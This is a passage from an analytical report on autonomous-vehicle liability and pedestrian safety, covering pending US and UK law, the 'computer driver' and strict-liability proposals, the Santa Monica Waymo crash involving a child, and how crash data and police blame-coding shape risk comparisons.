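School-bus violations are also easy for a regulator to pursue, because the rule is clear, the potential victims are children, and the buses carry cameras. An adult hit mid-block at night attracts less sympathy, and the police may blame her in their report. Regulators and newspapers might therefore overlook the crashes for which the company pays the least.

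### American law at the end of 2026

The proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute in the United States dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case arguing that their system poses no unreasonable risk. As introduced, U.S. Congress' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require the system to respond appropriately to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users "likely to be present". A developer could read "likely" narrowly, as with "foreseeable" in IEEE's standard, and leave out people who cross where the map shows no crossing.

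The bill would stop states from banning a vehicle that has such a safety case. States would keep their traffic laws, and a manufacturer that complied would still be liable under ordinary injury law, so the rules about a pedestrian's share of blame would not change.

Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, the leading Democrat behind it, had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no. Its supporters had not reached a bipartisan agreement by June. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, an earlier bill stalled in the Senate in 2018, when trial lawyers objected that companies could force injured people into private arbitration, and cycling and pedestrian groups wanted more protection for vulnerable road users.

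Legislation on driverless trucks has got further. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that a House committee voted 62 to 2 in May 2026 for a highway bill that would require manufacturers to show that an autonomous truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. Despite the title, only the committee had approved the bill. It was apparently still pending on 18 November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) described a campaign against it.

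Federal regulators have mostly been removing obstacles to autonomous vehicles. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA withdrew a proposed voluntary safety programme for them in June, though it still requires companies to report crashes. It also proposed letting cars that no human will ever drive go without a brake pedal. These cars would have to stop within the same distance as any other. But the standard would not cover whether they brake at the right moment, which NHTSA called "an independent question", so a car could meet it and still not slow down for a pedestrian at the kerb.

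State law decides most of what matters to an injured pedestrian, including right of way, the duty of care and the effect of her own mistakes. State rules for autonomous vehicles also vary, but Arizona's and California's rules on who is responsible for a traffic violation do not determine who pays for an injury. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that states were still writing rules for driverless trucks in August 2026, amid public wariness and some litigation.

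### Treating the computer as a driver

Koopman and Widen (2023), in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, proposed bringing these crashes back under ordinary negligence law by treating the driving system as a "computer driver", a legal fiction like the one that lets a corporation sign contracts. A jury could find the computer driver negligent if it drove less carefully than an attentive and unimpaired human would have in similar circumstances. The injured person would not have to find the faulty line of code or prove that a better design existed.

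This would be a big improvement for the woman at the kerb. Her lawyer could show the jury a video and ask whether a careful person would have driven past her at 30 mph. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), Widen and Koopman added that the new category would leave liability with the states. Without it, replacing a human driver with equipment might shift the subject to federal regulators, who are responsible for vehicle equipment.

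One objection is that a human standard is too low for a machine with lidar, no blind spots and very fast reactions. The computer driver would not be negligent for hitting a person who runs out if a human could not have stopped in time, even if the car could have. Koopman and Widen's wording reduces the problem slightly, since it compares the car with an attentive driver rather than an average one. A legislature could also require the system to use whatever abilities it has, much as courts expect a person with special skills to use them.

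Treating the computer as a driver also doesn't change how the pedestrian's own fault affects her damages. If she was 60% at fault, she would still get $400,000 in California and nothing in Texas. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman proposed limits on contributory negligence so that companies could not use the complexity of shared control to avoid liability. But those limits apply to people who take over driving from a machine, and a pedestrian never had control of the car. Koopman and Widen have argued elsewhere that an acceptably safe vehicle must avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, even if it reduces crashes overall. A rule protecting pedestrians' damages would fit that principle well.

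### Strict liability for manufacturers

Another proposal is strict liability, which would make manufacturers pay for the harm their driverless cars cause even when the manufacturer was not careless. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, suggested in *Driven to Safety* (2017) that this rule might suit a driverless world. It argued that strict liability would push manufacturers to make vehicles as safe as possible and spare the public the cost of crashes that people could not control. Trial lawyers would benefit from easier claims, but the argument has merit because the manufacturer chooses the software, can spread the cost over millions of trips, and would no longer gain from arguing over what counts as careful.

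Companies would also have to pay for some crashes that no car could have avoided. That could raise fares and slow the adoption of vehicles that may be safer than human drivers. Human drivers, meanwhile, would still pay only if someone proved they were careless. A legislature could reduce this imbalance by applying strict liability to all motor vehicles, as Germany does.

Someone also has to decide whether the car caused the harm, which is not simple when a person walks into the side of it. Many American states reduce damages for the injured person's fault even in strict product liability cases. In the $1 million example, the company would still pay $400,000 under strict liability with comparative fault. It would gain the full 5 cents from slowing down only if the law also limited reductions for the pedestrian's fault, as French and Dutch law do.

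### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain uses a human standard in deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle to drive itself only if the vehicle can travel safely and legally, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. For safety, ministers must prepare a statement of principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from British criminal law, which defines careless driving as driving below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

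According to the government's consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Law Commissions, the public bodies that review the law in Britain, had considered two alternatives. One was to be safer overall than the average human driver, and the other was to be as safe as a human driver who never causes an at-fault accident. The second would have brought blame into the safety test, much as the "no at-fault collisions" score does in benchmarks, so a car that kept hitting people who stepped out illegally might have passed.

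The draft statement, published in June 2026, leaves out blame. Under the draft, vehicles should predict hazards, be considerate around pedestrians, children and disabled people, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Developers who compare a vehicle with human drivers should use drivers who follow the traffic rules and the Highway Code, including its advice to give way to people waiting to cross at junctions.

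When an earlier government proposed the "careful and competent driver" standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some critics thought it was too low for machines that don't get tired or drunk. Developers replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or could measure one, and that it would conflict with the international regulation now being prepared. Members of the public in government workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a careful and competent driver, as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

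The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because small early fleets would not produce enough data to test it. That objection is reasonable for now, but without numbers, an official assessing a car still has to decide whether a careful driver would slow down for someone standing mid-block, and the draft principles do not settle that question.

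The test also isn't in use yet. The consultation ran until 9 September, and the statement is due before Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association. The test doesn't determine who pays for an injury either. Under a separate 2018 law, the vehicle's insurer compensates people hurt by a car that was driving itself, and can reduce the payment for their own carelessness.

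### The child in Santa Monica

The human standard can be applied to a real crash in Santa Monica, California. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school. It turned onto 24th Street, where five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. According to the NTSB, a nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth car, walked toward its front and crossed quickly between it and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, which had been travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front-right headlight.

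The child hit by a Waymo robotaxi near a Santa Monica elementary school fell, then walked to the kerb and did not need an ambulance. Police had reported no injuries, but Waymo later reported minor ones, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026). It was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* reported that some critics called for Waymo to suspend its service, while some local advocates defended the company.

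Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph, which would have been far worse. Although Waymo ran the comparison itself, the car evidently reacted well.

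The comparison assumes that the human was also driving at 17 mph when she appeared. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so driving slightly slower beforehand would have made a large difference. A rough calculation from Waymo's figures suggests that its car would have stopped short of her if it had been going a little under 16 mph when she appeared at the same distance. The modelled human, with reactions and brakes unchanged, would have stopped in time from 10 mph. A human driving at a lower speed could therefore have done better than Waymo's car, despite reacting more slowly.

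California forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, so a careful driver may need to go slower than the posted limit. The crash happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. NHTSA noted in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) that it was drop-off time and that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", including whether it kept to the posted limits. NTSB is investigating separately, and neither agency appears to have published its conclusions.

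NHTSA wrote that the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, but NTSB, drawing on video, later wrote that her family's car and the Suburban were waiting in a queue at the stop sign. Either way, children are likely to get out of cars stopped beside a school in the morning.

Waymo would have a strong case if the standard were the average driver, because 17 mph was well below the limit where the crash happened and plenty of human drivers go faster past schools. Koopman and Widen's standard of an attentive driver and Britain's standard of a careful and competent one are harder to meet, because both drivers should notice the children and the blocked view and slow down before anybody runs out.

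Waymo's newer model, ReD, could help to answer the question. Unlike the older model behind the 14 mph figure, it covers the run-up to a crash, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). The paper behind it, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), criticises earlier models for covering only particular scenarios or single aspects of avoidance, such as response time. Waymo could start the simulation at the school gate and see how fast the model's careful driver passes the queue, but it does not appear to have published such a test.

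A jury could reasonably decide that a careful driver would have passed those cars at 10 or 12 mph. Slowing to 10 mph for 50 metres would have delayed an empty taxi by less than five seconds. According to Axios, Waymo said the car had performed exactly as planned, so Waymo apparently intended it to pass a school queue at 17 mph.

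## Risk shift: pedestrian deaths, recorded blame and the driverless record

A single crash like the one in Santa Monica can't show whether driverless cars put more risk on pedestrians in general. People who say they do could be making several different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| More pedestrians get hurt in total | Pedestrian injuries per mile for driverless cars and human drivers on similar streets, and how far each kind of car drives |
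| Pedestrians make up a larger share of the people hurt | Injuries to pedestrians and to everyone else, for both kinds of car |
| Crossing outside a crosswalk gets more dangerous | Injuries per crossing, counted separately at crosswalks and elsewhere |
| Pedestrians wait longer, walk further or take more of the blame | Waiting times, walking distances and legal outcomes on the same streets |

Pedestrians can make up a larger share of the injured even when fewer of them are hurt. Suppose human drivers injure 100 people a year in one district, 80 in vehicles and 20 on foot. Driverless cars then replace the human drivers, and the yearly toll falls to 20 people in vehicles and 10 on foot. Pedestrians' share of the injured rises from a fifth to a third, but the number hurt falls by half. Most pedestrians would gladly accept the change, although they might ask why people in vehicles benefited more.

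Researchers could compare driverless cars with today's human drivers, with a sober driver who always watches the road, or with the same cars programmed to slow down more often. Nearly all published figures are based on the first comparison.

### Where pedestrians die

Drivers killed a projected 6,732 pedestrians in the United States in 2025, according to Jackson, Raymond and Macek's (2026) *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA). That was 7% fewer than in 2024 and the third yearly decline in a row, but 5% more than in 2019. California accounted for nearly half of the decline from 2024.

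The federal count of pedestrian deaths is usually about 2% lower than the states' count. For 2024, the states reported 7,237 deaths and the federal database listed 7,080. The federal database includes only people who die within 30 days of a crash on a public road, while some states also count later deaths and deaths in car parks. Some states also treat people on skateboards or electric scooters as pedestrians. The projection for 2025 comes from state figures, so comparing it with the federal figure for 2024 would make the fall in deaths look like 5% instead of 7%.

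According to Jackson and colleagues, 74.6% of the pedestrian deaths in the 2024 federal data happened away from intersections, and 62.2% happened where there was no sidewalk. Of the deaths for which the lighting was known, 76.5% happened in the dark.

Critics of Washington State's jaywalking bill used a figure like the first of these as evidence against changing the law, but pedestrians killed away from an intersection were not necessarily crossing improperly. Some were walking along a road with no sidewalk or standing next to a broken-down car. About 1,160 pedestrians died on interstates and other freeways, where the victims include stranded motorists, construction workers and tow-truck drivers. Those deaths explain only a little of the pattern, since about 70% of the remaining deaths still occurred away from intersections.

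The figure also mixes lawful and unlawful crossings. It covers crossings away from intersections, but a pedestrian in a marked mid-block crosswalk has the right of way. In California, a person who crosses mid-block when the nearest car is far away has not failed to yield to anyone. Someone killed while crossing against the signal at a corner, however, is counted among the intersection deaths.

Missing sidewalks make improper crossing even harder to define. An unmarked crosswalk is the extension of a sidewalk across the road, so where there is no sidewalk, a pedestrian may have no right of way anywhere nearby.

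The death figures also don't account for how often people cross in each place, and Jackson and colleagues point out that the country has no good national figures even for how far people walk. Suppose that everyone who died was crossing the road, and that three-quarters of them were away from intersections. If only a quarter of all crossings happen away from intersections, a crossing there is nine times as deadly as one at an intersection. If three-quarters do, the two are equally deadly.

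Vehicle speed matters too. In recent years, 11.9% of pedestrian crashes were fatal when the vehicle was going straight ahead, compared with 1.1% when it was turning. Cars turn at intersections and mostly go straight between them, so more people would die mid-block even if drivers hit the same number in both places.

An estimated 36,699 crashes involved people who dashed or darted into the road, and 6% of those crashes were fatal. That is about 2,200 deaths, compared with more than 36,000 pedestrian deaths in total over the same years. Pedestrians who run out too late for anyone to stop are therefore a small part of the national toll, although this case comes up most often in arguments about what a driver can reasonably foresee.

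The federal figures suggest that a planner that becomes less cautious mid-block at night does so where pedestrians are most likely to die. They don't show that most of the pedestrians killed behaved badly.

### How a crash report assigns blame

Police officers usually make the first official record of what a pedestrian did wrong. Noland, Klein and colleagues (2022) reviewed the police reports on pedestrian deaths in New Jersey in 2012, when the state recorded 157. On the form, officers pick a code for what the pedestrian was doing before the crash. Some picked "jaywalking" even though their own description placed the victim at an intersection, where crossing was legal. In some cases, the officer apparently didn't understand the state's law on unmarked crosswalks at T-intersections.

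The reports ranged from a single sentence to more than a dozen pages. Free training was available, but many police departments couldn't spare the time. Only two reports included a measurement of the light at the scene. Many cars store their speed before a crash, but officers need special equipment and a warrant to get it. An officer can therefore establish where the victim was standing much more easily than how fast the car was going.

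A pedestrian killed in a crash cannot give an account of it, but the driver usually can. Noland and colleagues noted whether each driver had seen the victim beforehand or said that the person "appeared out of nowhere". That may honestly describe what the driver saw, but a driver who had been looking at a phone would say the same thing. In almost a quarter of pedestrian deaths nationally in 2024, the driver fled.

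*Appendix D Collision Typing Tables* (2022), a breakdown of pedestrian collisions in Santa Ana, California, shows how a code becomes a finding of fault. In 48% of the collisions categorized as involving people in the roadway, police cited section 21954(a), the duty to yield outside a crosswalk, and the table describes the pedestrian as "usually at fault". Its examples of people in the street include children running into it and someone standing beside a parked car. The category also includes people whom police had miscoded, who had been on the sidewalk crossing a driveway.

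A violation code shows which rule the pedestrian broke, but not whether the driver was also careless. An analyst who counts only codes therefore leaves out the driver's duty of care.

National figures on behaviour have similar weaknesses. Police recorded speeding in 8.1% of pedestrian deaths in 2024. They recorded it only when they believed that the driver exceeded the posted limit and that this contributed, so a driver doing 45 mph in the dark on a 45 mph road doesn't count. Police recorded distraction by the pedestrian in 29.2% of deaths and by the driver in 21.7%. The pedestrian figure has nearly doubled since 2019, but Jackson and colleagues warn that states have been recording distraction more aggressively and that a driver's distraction can be harder for others to see.

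Some researchers have reexamined the crash reports. Volunteers at the nonprofit Oregon Walks, working with a law firm, spent more than 1,400 hours, or about 29 hours per crash, on the 48 fatal pedestrian crashes in Portland from 2017 to 2019, according to Streetsblog USA's *This Is How Cities Should Analyze Crashes That Kill Peds* (2021). That time let them examine road design as well as who broke a rule. Stiles and Miller (2024), in *The built environment and the determination of fault in urban pedestrian crashes*, looked for street features that influence who is blamed.

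Researchers who rely on police reports cannot recover details that the reports leave out. For example, *Procedures for analyzing police reports* (2021) notes that they learn of a victim's lasting mental disability only if the report mentions it. A person who was unable to follow the crossing rules may therefore appear in the data as someone who chose not to.

Police records do not always blame the pedestrian. *How the news victim blames pedestrians in crashes*, an advocacy group's article, cites a Minneapolis study of ten years of crashes that found the motorist at fault in 62% of them, most often for failing to yield. That study judged fault from what each party was doing before the crash, and it was not limited to deaths, so many of the victims could have told their side. The New Jersey errors don't show how often police get the blame wrong, but they are reason enough not to treat a count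 of "jaywalking" deaths as a measure of careless walking. Bruce Cobb made the same complaint about the statistics of 1924.

### Seven injury crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo's safety comparison avoids much of this problem because it counts injuries regardless of blame. By the end of June 2026, the company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports that they were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian. It estimates that human drivers would have been in 93 such crashes over the same distance, an estimated reduction of 93%.

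With only seven crashes, luck could have made the reduction look larger or smaller than it really is. A standard calculation puts it between about 84% and 97% with 95% confidence, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the calculation treats the 93 as exact, and a bigger concern is that this number may be wrong.

Waymo builds the human benchmark in four steps:

1. It takes injury crashes from police records in the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on surface streets.
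2. It divides them by the miles that people drove there.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.
4. It raises the result to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police.

The allowance for unreported crashes is a national figure, and the true figure may vary by city. Without the allowance, the benchmark would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's 7 would still be 89% below that.

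The weighting by location probably matters more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, made its own comparison using whole urban areas, including places such as Oakland where Waymo's taxis were not running. Its figures, in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), imply that human drivers in those areas had about 0.084 reported pedestrian crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark is about 0.34, four times as high. Underreporting accounts for part of the gap, and most of the rest presumably comes from Waymo's concentration on busy districts, where drivers pass many more pedestrians.

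At the lower rate, human drivers would have had about 23 pedestrian crashes over Waymo's mileage instead of 93. Waymo's 7 would then be 69% fewer, with a range of roughly 37% to 88%. This test is deliberately harsh on Waymo, since it compares driving in city centres with driving in suburbs and ignores unreported crashes. Waymo still comes out well ahead, although the exact figure of 93% is less certain than its prominence suggests.

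Total injuries depend on mileage as well as the injury rate per mile. By Waymo's figures, its cars would have to drive about 13 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before pedestrian injuries rose. But a robotaxi ride that replaces a walk adds driving without replacing any. Teoh and colleagues caution that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse some of the benefit to the population.

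### One pedestrian crash in the independent study

Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo directly with human drivers. They read the crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of the 736 crashes across all companies, 22% met or might have met that test. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of those over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers.

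Only one of the 64 involved a pedestrian, when human drivers would have had about four. The best estimate is therefore a 76% reduction, but the range runs from 97% fewer pedestrian crashes to 69% more. The study provides good independent evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often, but it can't settle whether they hit fewer pedestrians. (It is independent in the sense that IIHS paid for it. Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for conducting such studies.)

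The reasonable-person test excluded most of the contacts with people on foot. Of the 39 reported for all companies' vehicles, some of which had a human supervisor on board, the researchers judged 33 too minor for a police report. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, they generally assumed that nobody would have called the police. This makes the comparison fair, because human drivers don't report such incidents either, but it leaves some injured people out of both the autonomous-vehicle and human-driver counts.

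Another problem with the federal reports is that the companies write the descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the descriptions and checked the results against separate fields on the form. According to the recorded points of contact, the automated vehicle was the striking party in 26 crashes. The model classified it that way in only 7 of them, even though it was instructed to consider contact alone, and Jang concluded that the company's framing had influenced the classifications. Of 241 reports that recorded an injury on the form, 18 didn't mention it in the description, so the model classified those crashes as too minor for the police.

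These errors matter most when determining who hit whom. Teoh and colleagues found, relying on the companies' descriptions, that the automated vehicle struck the pedestrian in only two of the six more serious pedestrian crashes. Waymo's count of seven is less vulnerable to these errors because it mainly uses the injury field on the form. If a person walks into the side of a moving Waymo and gets hurt, the crash counts, although some benchmarks for scoring planners would ignore it.

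### Deaths, fast roads and better drivers

Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven far enough for the figure to be informative. Drivers nationally kill about 2.03 pedestrians per billion miles, a rate that would produce an average of about 0.55 deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. Average human drivers would more likely than not have killed no pedestrians over that distance. A company would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a pedestrian death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars kill pedestrians at a lower rate than the national average. Rates in city centres may differ from the national rate, which would change the distance needed.

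Simulations offer some evidence in the meantime. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. A car approaching someone who steps out mid-block has to respond, so the lower figure is more relevant to jaywalking.

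Waymo's record also reflects the kind of roads its cars use. In the IIHS study, nearly half of its crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with about 8% of the human drivers' crashes. In 2024, 63% of pedestrian deaths happened on arterials, the main roads that carry heavier traffic between districts. Quartz (2026) reported a related objection from analysts, that Waymo's taxis travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The cars might do just as well on other roads, but the published figures don't establish that.

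Other critics, including Streetsblog USA in *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), object to the comparison with average drivers. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving recklessly, and beating them doesn't make a car safe, as Teoh and colleagues also acknowledge. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can work out their crash rate.

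The objection is sound, but to match Waymo's seven crashes, careful drivers would have to injure pedestrians at about one-thirteenth of the average rate. At half the average rate, they would have been in about 46 crashes, and Waymo's total would still be 85% lower.

### Do pedestrians make up more of the injured?

Empty cars distort many comparisons between driverless taxis and human drivers. In the IIHS study, 48% of the Waymo cars involved in crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang found that this accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in how often a crash hurt anyone. Empty cars barely affect the comparison of pedestrian injuries, since a pedestrian is just as exposed to an empty car as to an occupied one.

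Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes that injured anyone, and 7 of them, or 3.8%, injured a pedestrian. For human drivers, the corresponding figures are 93 out of about 1,024, or 9.1%. Waymo's share is lower even though empty cars should raise it by reducing the number of people hurt inside vehicles. Waymo's cars have so far reduced pedestrian injuries proportionally more than injuries overall.

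These figures count crashes rather than injured people, so a crash that hurts four passengers counts once. They also group bruises with broken bones. Across all road users, Waymo reports about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, too few to estimate pedestrians' share of them.

### Crosswalks and the middle of the block

Waymo's published comparison and the IIHS study each put all pedestrians in a single category, so neither separates people at crosswalks from people crossing elsewhere. That distinction matters most for the argument about legal categories, because a planner that slows at crosswalks and keeps its speed mid-block could reduce injuries in both places, but by much more at crosswalks.

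Even if all seven of Waymo's pedestrian injury crashes happened outside crosswalks, human drivers would have caused fewer there only if less than 8% of their 93 expected crashes were outside crosswalks. Allowing for chance raises that threshold to about 15%. The national data don't give the exact share, but one that low seems unlikely, since three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen away from intersections. People who cross mid-block are therefore probably safer around a Waymo than around an average driver.

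Seven crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's cars protect people mid-block as well as people at crosswalks. Suppose human drivers' crashes split evenly between the two locations, and six of Waymo's seven happened mid-block. Even if the cars protected both groups equally well, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about one time in eight.

Researchers could start on the question now, because Waymo publishes the federal report number for each crash it counts. Anyone can use that number to look up the crash description and try to establish where the person was. Waymo could do this more reliably from its recordings, and could add near misses and hard braking, which are far more common than injuries. It would then need to divide these counts by the number of people who crossed in each place. Its cars are unusually well equipped to count them.

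### Insurance claims depend on blame

Waymo has also compared its insurance claims with those of human drivers, in work with the reinsurance company Swiss Re. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results. Over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. It had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively, than drivers of recent models with modern safety features.

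Insurers have good reasons to track claims carefully, and claims data can include crashes that nobody reported to the police. But these are liability claims, in which an injured person demands money from someone they consider legally responsible. A pedestrian in Austin who was mostly to blame would recover nothing under Texas law, and so might never make a claim.

An invented example shows how this could hide a risk shift. Suppose human drivers injure 10 pedestrians who had the right of way and 10 who should have yielded, and only those with the right of way make claims. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet injures 1 pedestrian with the right of way and 10 without it. Claims fall by 90%, but injuries fall by only 45%, and pedestrians without the right of way are no safer than before.

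The law filters claims against human drivers in the same way, so the comparison misleads only if driverless cars are better at avoiding crashes they would be blamed for than other crashes. A planner that learns from an at-fault collision score could easily develop this bias. Waymo's injury figures show no sign of it, since pedestrian injuries of every kind have fallen about as far as the claims. Outsiders couldn't make that check for a company that published only its claims.

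### Companies that do not publish their mileage

Waymo's figures don't include the two best-known serious crashes between automated cars and pedestrians, Uber's in Tempe and Cruise's in San Francisco. Uber's is also missing from the federal crash reports because it happened three years before the federal reporting rule took effect.

Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were or might have been serious enough for a police report, two of which involved pedestrians. They counted 10 such crashes for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, including those with a supervisor. Only Waymo publishes how far its cars drive without a human driver, which, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), makes it impossible to know how common crashes are for the other companies.

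Waymo's good results therefore don't apply to the rest of the industry. They may not be typical, since a company with a poor crash rate has little reason to volunteer its mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommended that the government require every operator to report its miles by month and location, and whether a human was supervising. If operators also reported whether each pedestrian was in a crosswalk, regulators could look for a risk shift without reading hundreds of descriptions.

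### Compared with a more cautious car

Crash records don't show whether pedestrians wait longer or walk further because of driverless cars. A fleet could have an excellent safety record partly because people have learned to stay out of its way. To measure these effects, researchers would need to observe the same crossings before and after driverless taxis arrived and count how often the cars yield. Changes in who is blamed for crashes are also hard to trace because settlements are often private. Good recordings from the cars could correct a police report that wrongly cites jaywalking, if the company releases them.

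Based on the crash figures, a more cautious Waymo would have prevented at most seven pedestrian injury crashes over 271 million miles, or one for every 39 million. That is a small benefit to weigh against the delay from slowing down beside every occupied kerb. But the number of crashes prevented would grow with the fleet, and a planner could limit the delay by slowing down only where the view is blocked or children are nearby.

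The seven crashes, which probably include the one in Santa Monica, are also few enough to study one by one. Waymo could rerun them in simulation at lower approach speeds and publish how many the car would have avoided and how many seconds the extra caution would have added to each trip.

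## Fair risk: does breaking a crossing rule weaken a person's claim to protection?

Suppose Waymo reran its seven pedestrian crashes and found that slower approaches would have spared three people, all of whom had stepped out when they should have waited. Suppose also that driving this way would have added a few seconds to every trip. We can't tell from crash figures whether the company owed those people the delay. That depends on whether someone who breaks a crossing rule has the same claim to protection as someone who follows it. So does the fourth premise of the critics' argument, that putting extra risk on pedestrians is unjustified.

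### The case for protecting rule-breakers less

The argument has four steps:

1. Crossing rules let people predict one another, which makes everyone safer.
2. An adult who knowingly breaks a crossing rule accepts a risk and creates a danger that nobody else chose.
3. If that danger has to fall on somebody, it should fall on the person who created it.
4. Protecting rule-breakers can move the danger to people who obeyed the rules, such as passengers in the car.

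Crossing rules do make people more predictable, but that is a poor reason to ignore a forecast that someone is about to break one.

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that danger should fall on whoever created it. In his main example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall and land in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, can't stop in time and must either hit them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks it would be wrong to steer toward Sven, even though that would kill one person instead of three, because the students' recklessness forced the choice.

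Kauppinen calls the students "liable" to the harm, meaning that hitting them would not violate their rights, even though they don't deserve to be hurt. Liability comes in degrees and has conditions. In the work on self-defence that Kauppinen draws on, people are responsible for a danger only if they acted voluntarily, could have foreseen the risk, and had an alternative that was not unreasonably burdensome.

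In the example, Ricky will hit somebody whatever she does, and if she spares the students, Sven will suffer instead. The taxi approaching the woman at the kerb can slow down before she moves, which delays its passenger by only a second or two. Even if the woman ought to bear a danger that must fall on somebody, the example doesn't show that the taxi may leave her in a danger it could remove with so short a delay.

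A driver who slams on the brakes for someone crossing illegally "shifts risk from the pedestrian to the people in the car", as Maxmen wrote in *Self-driving car dilemmas reveal that moral choices are not universal*. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, cite a finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. But passengers have seat belts and a metal shell, so a stop that bruises them may save a pedestrian's life. Slowing early and gently reduces the risk to passengers too, so that risk is a reason to limit violent manoeuvres, but not to keep up speed past someone who may step out.

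### The case for protecting everyone equally

Defenders of equal protection argue from the greater danger that cars pose to others. A two-tonne car at 30 mph has about 2,600 times the kinetic energy of a 70 kg person walking, so careless driving endangers everyone nearby, while a careless pedestrian mostly endangers herself. The Highway Code's hierarchy of road users is based on the same reasoning.

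Kauppinen discusses Jeff McMahan's example of a cautious driver who loses control of a well-maintained car in a freak accident and heads for a pedestrian. McMahan holds that even this driver is liable to the harm, because driving is a voluntary activity that people know can endanger others. Kauppinen concludes that designers should by default let the higher chance of harm fall on the car's user, not on an innocent outsider.

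A jaywalker isn't a wholly innocent outsider, so both sides may bear some responsibility. But a taxi passenger chose only to take a ride, while the company chose the speed and earns the fare. If the taxi is empty, there is no passenger to protect, and slowing down mostly just causes delay.

Another argument is that no legislature has decided people should die for jaywalking. The usual penalty is a fine, and some places have dropped even that. One objection is that a risk is not a punishment, since a climber who falls off a mountain hasn't been punished for climbing. That is true of the climber, but engineers choose how fast a car passes an occupied kerb, and no one makes a comparable choice about how dangerous a mountain is.

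Some people also can't comply. A five-year-old doesn't foresee the danger, and a wheelchair user may have no usable crossing within reach. Neither meets the usual conditions for responsibility. For other adults, much depends on how long the detour is. In Tempe, walking to the nearer crosswalk and back to a point directly across the road would have taken almost three minutes at a normal pace. If only the farther crosswalk had existed, the detour would have taken about 20 minutes. It's reasonable to ask most people to walk an extra three minutes, but probably not 20.

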